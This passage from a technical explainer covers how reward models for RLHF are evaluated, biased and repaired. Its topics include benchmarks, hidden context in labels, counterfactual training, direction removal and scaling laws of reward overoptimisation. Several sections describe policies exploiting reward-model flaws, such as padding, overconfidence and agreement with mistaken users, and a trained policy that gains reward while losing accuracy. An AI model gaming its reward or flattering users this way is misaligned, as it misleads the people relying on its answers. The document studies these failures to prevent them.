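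A reward model may penalise stereotypes even when the alternative is irrelevant. Another StereoSet comparison pairs a stereotypical sentence that fits the context with an irrelevant one that doesn't. One reward model, InternLM2-7B, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs. This is consistent with a model that had learned to penalise stereotypes but not that an answer must still make sense. The preference reversed when Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text. InternLM2-7B then favoured the relevant sentence in most pairs, as the other four models did.

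Developers can learn something about a reward model's safety and morality from its score on a standard benchmark, but little about its gender bias. Across 24 models, the original RewardBench score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, morality and ethics tests, and −0.09 with the size of gender bias on a separate test. Among the 13 dedicated reward models alone, the 0.80 correlation fell to 0.48 and was no longer statistically significant.

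Agreement can also differ between groups of people, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show whose judgements a model matches. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that steering the models was not enough to fix this. Christian and colleagues traced some of the differences between reward models to the language models they started from.

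### What accuracy predicts about a policy

Whether a reward model with a higher benchmark score will produce a better policy depends on how developers use it. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven collections of tasks, then had 113 reward models each pick the best. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. This use closely resembles the benchmark, since in both cases the reward model chooses from a small, fixed set.

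Benchmark scores were less closely tied to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model, called the policy, with 17 different reward models. The policy began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks, and the better runs reached about 60. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of similar quality. When the reward model came from a different family of language models than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts, the policy often did much worse, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for this kind of training but "not sufficient".

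Other benchmarks show similar limits. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and policy performance, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. The 0.55 is based on only four reward models and falls just short of statistical significance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of its time, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse policies.

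One reason is that accuracy does not measure the size of the gaps between scores. The reward model in the Schrödinger example passes the test when it scores the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. During reinforcement learning, a lead of 0.01 gives the policy almost no incentive to choose the correct word, while adding detail to the wrong answer raises its score by 0.19. The answers the reward model scores also change as the policy trains. If the policy learns to write in a style the benchmark does not contain, the benchmark score no longer measures how well the reward model judges the policy's answers.

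### What one score can represent

So far, the tests have mostly assumed that one answer is better for everyone. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes how developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as in choosing between two poems or two tones of voice. People may then disagree without anyone being wrong, and a single score has to combine their judgements.

Suppose that 60% of labels rank A above B, 60% rank B above C and 60% rank C above A. No scores fit these labels better than three equal ones, because the labels that push A above B offset those that push A below C, and the same holds for B and C. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.673 for a model that predicted 60% each time, so a developer who looked only at the loss would hardly notice the pattern.

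The cycle in this example can arise even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose 80% of people are divided equally among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the other 20% equally among the three reverse rankings. Together, their preferences produce the cycle. Collecting more labels from the same people would not make the best single score informative.

A single score can also go wrong when the majority preference is clear. Suppose A is a short answer about a medicine, and B adds a warning. The warning is irrelevant to 60% of users, who gain 1 unit of benefit from the shorter answer. The other 40% have a condition that makes the medicine dangerous, and they lose 5 units without the warning. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score, even though its average effect compared with B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

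This result depends on people consistently choosing the option that is better for them. Suppose instead that each person chooses with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model, with their gain or loss from A as the difference in scores. Those who gain 1 from A pick it 73% of the time, and those who lose 5 pick it less than 1% of the time. A wins only 44% of comparisons, so B gets the higher score. How consistently people choose therefore gives some information about how much they care. If the gains and losses are three times as large, people choose more consistently, and A wins 57% of comparisons and again gets the higher score. High stakes can thus make comparison labels less informative about the average effect.

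Even if the reward model predicted every gain and loss correctly, someone would still have to decide how to combine them. The table shows which answer is better under each of three common rules.

| Effect of A compared with B | Majority | Highest average | Best for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% gain 1, 40% lose 5 | A | B | B |
| 60% gain 5, 40% lose 1 | A | A | B |
| 40% gain 5, 60% lose 1 | B | A | B |

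The choice of rule is part of the intended preference, but no comparison between A and B expresses it.

### Hidden context

Whether a user has the dangerous condition is an example of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced the term to this field in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Hidden context includes a labeller's tastes, knowledge and instructions. For example, some labellers for HH-RLHF judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but a standard reward model is trained on both groups' choices as if they were the same kind of label.

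When labels come from people with differing tastes, ordinary reward model training provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the alternatives. This can reverse the majority's choice between two answers. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A-B-C, 40% rank them B-C-A, and labellers compare every pair equally often. The reward model then ranks B above A, because B beats the alternatives 70% of the time on average and A only 60%, even though most people prefer A to B.

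| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The best-fitting model gives B the highest score and predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although labelers chose A in 60% of their comparisons of the two. Without C in the data, A would have scored highest. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data, an effect that the people who chose those answers may not have intended.

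Putting B first is the safer result if A is the short answer without the warning. But the reward model ranks B first because C was available for comparison, not because the labels show how badly A harms the minority.

### Giving the model more than one score

Siththaranjan and co-authors proposed having a reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution is a sign that people may disagree, and a developer can rank answers by a score near the bottom of the distribution instead of by the average. They reported that, on the mixed labels from HH-RLHF, ranking this way made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

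A distribution does not recover everything that single labels leave out. If 60% of the labels on a pair favour A, people may have firm tastes that split 60 to 40, or each person may be nearly indifferent and pick A 60% of the time. One label per person on one pair can't distinguish these cases. If everyone always picks the option they prefer, the labels also don't show how strong the preference is, so a harm of 5 to the minority would produce the same labels as a harm of 2.

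A general preference model deals with cycles by looking at both answers together instead of scoring each alone. One version gives every answer two numbers, u and v, and computes

gap(A, B) = u(A) × v(B) − v(A) × u(B)

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the gap, as it should. If A, B and C lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 0.68, every gap is 0.41 and the model predicts 60% for all three comparisons in the cycle. This fits the labels, but no single answer is best, so a policy could instead aim for a mixture of answers that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the example, it would write A, B and C equally often. The model would still rank the short answer above the warning, because considering the answers together doesn't show how much people lose.

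Personalised reward models take as input information about the user that would otherwise be hidden context. This can be a description of the person, an identifier or a few of their earlier choices. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar and colleagues convert a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as input along with the prompt and answer. The same answer can then get different scores for different people.

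A reward model can infer a lot about a user's taste from a few choices if it can already recognise that taste. Suppose 60% of users like formal answers, 40% like casual ones, and everyone follows their taste in 80% of comparisons. If a new user picks the casual answer three times in a row, the odds that they like casual answers are (0.4/0.6) × 4³, or about 43 to 1. But the answers in each comparison must differ only in formality, and a person has many tastes.

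Learning each person's preferences from scratch would require far more data than developers have. PRISM has only about 41 pairs per user, far too few to include an exception as rare as the one about dangerous medicines. A personalised model must therefore learn most of its rules from everyone's labels and use the individual's labels to choose among them. This works better for differences such as formality than for rare exceptions. It also doesn't settle when a person's taste should count, since a user who always picks answers without warnings may still need one.

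### When the prompt states the taste

If the user says in the prompt what kind of answer they want, that preference is no longer hidden from the reward model, so a single score can represent it. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether current reward models' scores reflect such stated preferences.

For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers with different profiles of formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then read all four answers and wrote a prompt for each that made it the most suitable. In one set about the meaning of "armed robbery", a request for a precise legal definition is paired with a terse, formal answer, and a request for an explanation at a community safety workshop for teenagers is paired with a long, casual one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so every task has 12 prompts, three for each answer.

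Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The table shows how often some of them chose the right answer from a pair, how often they chose it from all four, and how often they ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings of a request.

| Model | Right from two | Right from four | Same ranking for all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
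| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rank all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to score each answer | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The best accuracy in choosing among four answers was 49.27%. Chance is 25%, and a reward model that always chose the same answer, whatever the prompt asked for, would score the same, because it would be right for exactly three of the 12 prompts. A model could reach 49% by following the stated taste perfectly for about a third of the prompts and ignoring it for the rest. The two implicit reward models in the main comparison, which developers had trained with DPO, chose correctly only about 30% of the time, so the request had little effect on which answer they put first.

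High consistency alone does not show that a model understands the prompt. A model that ignored the prompt would score 100% on consistency, because rewording the prompt would not change its rankings. A useful model also needs high accuracy, and the small Skywork model comes closest to having both. The much larger Qwen3-235B matches its accuracy, but its rankings often change with the wording.

Reward models' accuracy drops from 70% on pairs to 49% on four answers, mostly because picking the best of four is harder than picking the better of two. By the Bradley–Terry calculation used for RewardBench 2, an answer that wins 70% of pairs would come first among four about 44% of the time. Zhou and Li take the drop as evidence that reward models struggle to find the best of several candidates. The 70% on pairs is a more serious problem, because it is a low score when the prompt itself states what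 the user wants.

Comparing results on RewardBench 2 and RMGAP suggests that current reward models are much better at recognising general quality than at changing their standard to fit the request. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer from four in 84.1% of cases on RewardBench 2 but in only 46.6% on RMGAP. The wrong answers in RewardBench 2 are mostly bad for any user, while those in RMGAP would suit a different user.

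RMGAP may still exaggerate the weakness. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people checked only a random 20% of the data. If some prompts suit two of the answers equally well, even an ideal reward model would score below 100%. The tasks also test only style, so a reward model that adapts poorly to a request for a casual tone might still recognise that a user with a medical condition needs a warning.

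### Failure to learn and lack of agreement

An accuracy of 60% can have several causes that call for different remedies. Everyone may share a preference that the model has only partly learned. People may have stable but different tastes, so that even a perfect model without information about each person could match only the majority's preference. Or each person may be nearly indifferent between the two options. Collecting more than one label on the same pair can distinguish these cases. The table shows what would happen in each case.

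| Reason for the 60% | Two people agree | One person gives the same label twice |
|---|---|---|
| A shared, stable preference that the model has partly learned | 100% | 100% |
| Stable tastes that divide people 60 to 40 | 52% | 100% |
| Near indifference, with A chosen 60% of the time | 52% | 52% |

If a reward model misses a preference that people share, better training data or a better network could help. If people consistently disagree, the model needs information about the person, or someone has to decide whose preference should count. If people are nearly indifferent between two answers, there is little to learn, and the model should give both similar scores. The Ties domain in RewardBench 2 tests for this. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow, so their scores should differ by less than the gap between correct and incorrect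 answers.

Most preference collections have one label per pair, so researchers must often rely on indirect evidence. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models on HH-RLHF and measured how well the scores separated preferred answers from rejected ones, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. With text alone, every model stayed below 0.74. The best result rose to 0.84 when the models were also given each answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar its meaning was to the prompt.

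All four measurements come from text that the models had already read, so the text-only models had missed some of the predictable preferences in the labels. Disagreement among labellers therefore cannot explain the whole shortfall. The improvement doesn't show that the models learned a more complex rule, since length and refusal are the kinds of cue that reward models already tend to rely on too heavily.

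## Adding labels against a known bias

A developer who knows that a reward model relies too heavily on length can correct it with more labels. The developer takes an answer, writes a padded copy with the same content, labels the original as better and trains the model again. The two answers form a counterfactual pair, meaning that they differ in only one feature. Each label is corrective if the model prefers the padded copy. The developer can make such pairs for any prompt instead of waiting for rare cases to turn up. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 500 similar pairs gave a reward model a strong preference for bold text. Removing a preference may not take many pairs either, though it is harder to know when to stop adding them.

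### How a correction overshoots

In the length example, the longer answer won 90% of comparisons, so out of 1,000 pairs, 900 favour length and 100 count against it. At the start of training, each pair pushes with a strength of 0.5, so the total push on the length weight is 0.5 × (900 − 100) = 400. Each corrective pair takes 0.5 off this total, so adding 800 brings it to zero and adding 2,000 brings it to −600. If length were the only feature, its weight would settle at the logarithm of the ratio of the longer answer's wins to its losses.

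| Corrective pairs added | Longer answer wins | Longer answer loses | First push on length | Final weight | Chance given to the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 400 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 400 | 900 | 500 | 200 | 0.6 | 64% |
| 800 | 900 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 900 | 2,100 | −600 | −0.8 | 30% |

With 2,000 corrective pairs, the model penalises length itself. It would rank a one-line tip about sleep above the structured page unless some other feature outweighed the penalty. A developer who tested the model only on additional padded copies would not notice the overcorrection, because the model scores those copies lower with every pair added. The overcorrection shows up only on pairs where the longer answer is better.

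Labelling the original and the padded copy as equally good avoids the overshoot. A developer can count such a tie as half a win for each answer, which pushes the two scores together, whichever is higher. With 2,000 ties in place of the 2,000 corrective labels, the length weight settles at ln(1,900/1,100) = 0.55, and no number of ties can make it negative. Moya and colleagues' *Selective Tie Learning* builds on such labels. However, ties teach the model that padding does no harm, and most readers would disagree.

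### An experiment with five biases

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried counterfactual training on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user. For each feature, they collected 100 questions and had the language model GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of machine rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The vagueness pairs needed expert knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those.

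The study measures skew, which is how often a model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often the model's choice differs from the majority's. The target for skew is the rate at which people prefer the version with the feature, which need not be 50%. Four reward models trained on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs on average. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. The models also chose lists very often, but so did people.

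Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the amount of a feature correlated with the choice. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked the features, and +0.36 for a strong reward model, which favored them. Their paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. That is true of the size of the correlations but omits that their signs are opposite.

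The training labels explain part of the difference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, labellers chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it, far more often than people did in the rewritten pairs. The researchers suggest that a feature is more noticeable when nothing else differs. Jargon may also go with real expertise in ordinary answers, whereas a rewrite that adds only jargon adds no expertise. In that case, the original labels were not mistaken, but they did not isolate the effect of jargon.

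To correct the bias, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and still labeled the original chosen answer as preferred. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, a relative fall of about 18%, and the difference in skew between models and people roughly halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The researchers report these falls as 6.9% and 10.6%, but both figures are percentage points. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

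These averages hide large differences between the features. The changes in skew and miscalibration together show how many choices moved towards the human majority and how many moved away. For length, skew fell by 15.2 points and miscalibration by 3.4, so in every 100 pairs a net (15.2 + 3.4)/2 = 9.3 choices moved towards the majority and (15.2 − 3.4)/2 = 5.9 moved away.

| Feature | Change in skew, points | Change in miscalibration, points (95% interval) | Choices improved per 100 pairs | Choices worsened per 100 pairs |
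|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | 26.3 | 3.6 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | 21.4 | 4.4 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | 9.3 | 5.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | 2.7 | 7.4 |

Adding labels clearly worked for vagueness and jargon, which people rarely wanted. For length, the models chose the longer answer less often, but about 39% of the changed choices went against the majority. People preferred the longer answer in about a third of these pairs, so the result is close to what we would expect if training had just lowered the scores of all long answers. The intervals are wide, and the figures for length, sycophancy and lists are compatible with no change in miscalibration.

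The models already chose lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often, so there was no excess to correct. Training on the new pairs lowered both rates further, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call overcorrection. Their method makes this likely, because GPT-4o always adds the feature to the answer that had already lost. The labels are therefore probably right, but none of the new pairs shows a case where a list helps.

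### Newer models that penalise length

Developers of recent reward models have already curated their data to remove the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this preference: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one by Malik and colleagues, and an older one from OpenAssistant. They had a language model solve school mathematics problems many times and picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each, both usually under 200 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to about 480 words. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one.

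| Reward model | Correct solution short | Correct solution padded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The OpenAssistant model could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and its 83.7% comes entirely from a preference for length. The four newer models can recognise correct solutions but lose 7 to 25 points when the correct one is padded. The model by Malik and colleagues preferred the shorter wrong solution 44% of the time. A padded answer may reasonably score somewhat lower, but not so low that a wrong answer beats it. Some of the expanded solutions may contain new mistakes, which would exaggerate the effect.

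The newer models penalise length in the padded mathematics solutions, but their scores still rise with length on the answers in RewardBench 2, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers there may contain more of what people want, whereas the padded solutions contain only more words. A model's measured length bias can therefore be positive on one dataset and negative on another.

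Hedging is a clearer case of a conditional preference. Fein and colleagues argue that a capable reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one last. They tested this on four question sets by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. Hedging only the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with losses ranging from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Even when both versions were wrong, the models usually preferred the unhedged one.

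### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues correct such biases by editing the network's internal activity, without further training. Just before the scoring layer, the network represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h. A direction is a pattern of changes in these numbers, such as the one that distinguishes padded answers from short ones.

1. Collect answers with the feature and answers without it, for example padded and short solutions to the same problems.
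2. Average h over each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p.
3. For each new answer, compute p · h, which measures how strongly h contains the direction.
4. Subtract that amount of the direction from h and pass the rest to the scoring layer.

In symbols, with α for the strength of the correction (1 for full removal), the scoring layer receives

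h − α × (p · h) × p

In a small example, the network represents each answer with two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and the scoring layer gives them weights of 3 and −1. A padded correct answer with the values (1, 5) scores 3 − 5 = −2, and a short wrong answer with the values (0, 1) scores −1, so the wrong answer scores higher. Removing the length direction, (0, 1), changes the scores to 3 and 0, so the correct answer scores higher.

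On the mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised accuracy on padded correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% for the model by Malik and colleagues, and from 71.0% to 81.4% for the larger Skywork-Qwen model. Accuracy on short correct solutions changed by less than one point in all four newer models. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy on padded solutions fell to 46.6%, because it had no other useful signal once length was removed.

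Removal also nearly eliminated the loss from hedging, which ended up between −3.6 and 1.8 points. More surprisingly, it made the Skywork-Llama model's preference for plain answers depend on whether the model could identify the correct answer. On a broad set of exam questions, the model had preferred the plain version of the correct answer almost every time, whether or not it could identify that answer. After removal, it preferred the plain version 65% of the time when it could identify the answer and 34% when it could not. The network evidently represented something about whether the answer was right, but the general penalty on hedging had masked it.

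The right strength varies between models. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well a reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with its own choice of answer being correct. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Skywork-Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama, which had been using the statements fairly well. At half strength, Skywork-Llama's correlation stayed at 0.35. A developer therefore needs a test with known answers to set α.

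Removing the directions for length, position and hedging together seems to do little damage elsewhere, as average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Average accuracy in choosing the best of 64 mathematics solutions rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of that gain came from the OpenAssistant model, which improved by 3.6 points, while the newer models changed by 0.2 points or less.

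### Why removal fails for agreement

To test whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user, Fein and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt where the user suggests an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favored it in 24% (the larger Skywork-Qwen model) to 63% (the OpenAssistant model) of cases.

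The researchers then computed a direction from answers that agreed with the user and answers that did not, and removed it. On one collection, the larger Skywork-Qwen model's agreement with mistaken users fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But its agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%, on questions where the model was wrong and the user was right. On mathematics questions, the model by Malik and colleagues sided with mistaken users more often than before, in 88.7% of cases instead of 75.6%.

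This is because the direction for agreement overlaps with directions that carry useful information. If the removed direction p has an overlap of 0.1 with the direction the scoring layer uses for correctness, removing it eliminates 0.1², or 1%, of the effect of correctness on the score. With an overlap of 0.8, it eliminates 64%. Length and hedging are close to the first case because a sentence can be padded or hedged whether or not it is true.

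Agreement with the user is also evidence that an answer is right. If users are right four times out of five when choosing between two answers, their choice multiplies the odds that the suggested answer is right by 4. A score on the Bradley–Terry scale should then include a bonus of ln 4 ≈ 1.4 for agreement. With this bonus, a model would correctly defer to the user when it was only slightly confident in its own answer, but not when it was very confident. Removing the bonus discards this evidence, so on this view the target of 0% agreement with mistaken users is too strict, although rates near 60% on questions the model can answer are plainly too high. The bonus should also depend on the subject and the user, so one fixed direction is not enough to represent it.

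Fein and colleagues looked for a direction specific to mistaken agreement. A simple classifier working from h scored between 0.49 and 0.77 at separating agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Scores for separating long answers from short ones were between 0.84 and 1.00. They take this as independent evidence that agreement is a more complex kind of bias. The comparison is uneven, because the first task requires telling good uses of a feature from bad ones, while the second only requires detecting the feature. Good and bad uses of length might be just as hard to separate.

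### What other repairs need to know in advance

Other methods also reduce a feature's influence, but they differ in what the developer must supply. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) starts from a list of shortcuts. A simple rule measures some of them, such as length, and GPT-4o rates others, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10. Training then penalises any correlation between these measurements and the reward model's score. GPT-4o also rates creativity and helpfulness, which people often want.

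The resulting model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet it was right on only 46.9% of Hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The 2024 Skywork model, with the same number of parameters and different training data, was right on 46.6%. A reward model has to choose among answers to the same prompt, so a low correlation across all answers is weak evidence that a bias is gone. Fein and colleagues saw the same problem with an earlier method that adjusts scores for length after training. The method reduced the average correlation with length across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, but three of the four newer models ended up with a stronger link to length within prompts than before, now in favour of short answers.

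*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits that change an answer's surface but not its meaning, so it needs no list of unwanted features. During training, the method edits the chosen answer and checks how much the gap between its score and the rejected answer's score changes. Pairs whose gap changes a lot get less weight in the loss, down to a tenth of normal. On Hard pairs, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with four billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with eight billion, with almost no change on Easy pairs. The method has to repeat the check as the model learns. When the researchers fixed the pairs' weights before training, accuracy on Hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training.

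Reducing a pair's weight cannot reverse a preference, so this method is less likely to overcorrect than corrective labels. It can still lose information. If labellers chose an answer because its numbered steps were easier to follow, removing the numbering will change the gap, and the method will give a correct label less weight.

Proving that a method separates wanted from unwanted features would require more than preference data. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name three possible additions: experiments that change one feature at a time, trusted labels of true quality, and knowledge of which relationships stay the same across data sources.

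| Repair | What the developer must supply | What happens to the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual training | A way to add the feature, and a decision that the version with it should lose | Its weight falls, possibly below zero |
| Tie labels | Pairs that differ only in a feature that should not matter | Its weight shrinks towards zero |
| Removing a direction | Examples with and without the feature | The scoring layer no longer receives the direction |
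| Switching off internal features, as Sun and colleagues do | Matched pairs, and an existing sparse autoencoder for the network | The selected features stop affecting the score |
| Penalising correlation, as Ye and colleagues do | A list of shortcuts and a way to measure each one | Its overall correlation with the score approaches zero |
| Reweighting pairs, as in *DynaCF* | Edits that keep the meaning | Pairs that depend on it count for less |

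In every case someone must already suspect what the model is doing wrong. Finding errors that nobody has named is a separate problem.

### Where the pressure goes next

A policy trained against a repaired reward model may still get high scores by exploiting another flaw. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model against the Skywork-Llama reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the changes.

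The reward model already penalises hedging, and hedging also makes answers longer, so pressure to be brief gives the policy a second incentive to sound certain. Shorter answers may also have left less room to work out the facts. The experiment does not rule this out, and it used only one small policy and one reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful repair from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the policy later writes, and two policies can respond differently to the same repaired reward model. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to train a policy with the repaired model, or use it to select answers, and then measure both quality and other features such as confidence and sycophancy. The researchers reviewed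 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported enough evidence to certify success.

They distinguish two causes of overcorrection. The correction can be too large, as with the 2,000 corrective pairs, in which case a smaller one would fix the problem. The feature can also be partly informative, so that even removing it exactly takes away something people want. Adjusting the size of the correction generally does not help in the second case.

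### Removing a feature or learning when it matters

The 800 corrective pairs in the length example left length with a weight of zero, which is wrong for both the sleep question and the president question. Suppose instead that the network can give length a separate weight for each kind of prompt.

Suppose half of the 1,000 original pairs come from requests for advice and half from factual questions. Suppose also that the longer answer won 490 of the 500 advice pairs and 410 of the 500 factual pairs, perhaps because the longer factual answers were more accurate. The table shows what the two weights would predict after 800 corrective pairs, depending on how the developer divides those pairs between advice and factual questions.

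| Placement of the 800 corrective pairs | Chance given to the longer answer, advice | Chance given to the longer answer, facts |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 98% | 82% |
| 400 on each kind of prompt | 54% | 46% |
| All 800 on factual questions | 98% | 32% |

Spreading the corrective pairs evenly across question types nearly stops the reward model from judging answers by length. Putting them all on factual questions teaches it to prefer short answers to those questions without changing how it judges advice. Both plans use the same number of labels, but the second works only if the developer knows where the preference for length changes.

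Labels against padding are correct for advice too, since padding doesn't improve a tip about sleep. They do harm there because a model that measures only length cannot distinguish padding from useful steps. A network with a good representation of repetition could lower the score of padded answers and still rank the structured page highest. The developer would teach it the difference by including both pairs in which the longer answer wins because it adds something useful and pairs in which it loses because it adds only words.

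The same applies to the user who asks for a plain yes or no about two medicines. Corrective pairs that favour brevity whenever users ask for it would make the reward model more likely to reject the answer with the warning. Someone would have to think of this exception and add pairs that favour the answer with the warning.

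## Collecting labels where the reward model fails

Training a policy can reveal mistakes in a reward model that nobody anticipated. As the policy learns to raise its score, it moves towards answers the reward model overrates, and people can then label those answers. Labels on ordinary answers do not prevent this movement, because those answers come from the policy before training, when it rarely or never wrote the kind it produces afterwards.

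### The measured curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of answers changes as a policy is optimised against a learned reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a policy against each one, and treated the gold model's score as the true quality. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

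They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained policy and the original one give to the trained policy's answers. Picking the best of n answers gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

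best of n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α is the initial benefit of optimisation and β determines how soon further optimisation starts to lower quality. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

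Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds. Random errors in the score cannot explain the fall. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, with a variance of 3 for quality and 1 for noise, then each extra point of score brings 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 points of quality on average. Average quality therefore rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

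Larger reward models and more labels both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once did not improve the gold score, but collecting four times as many labels improved it considerably. The experiment did not test the effect of human error, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

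Later work has found similar limits elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Penalising length in those methods did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and finds that performance grows roughly in proportion to

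√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. Once ln M is the smaller of the two, only more labels help, and they help slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles ln M and raises performance by about 41%. The formula has no term for which answers people label, which is what a corrective loop changes.

### Low average error and a bad policy

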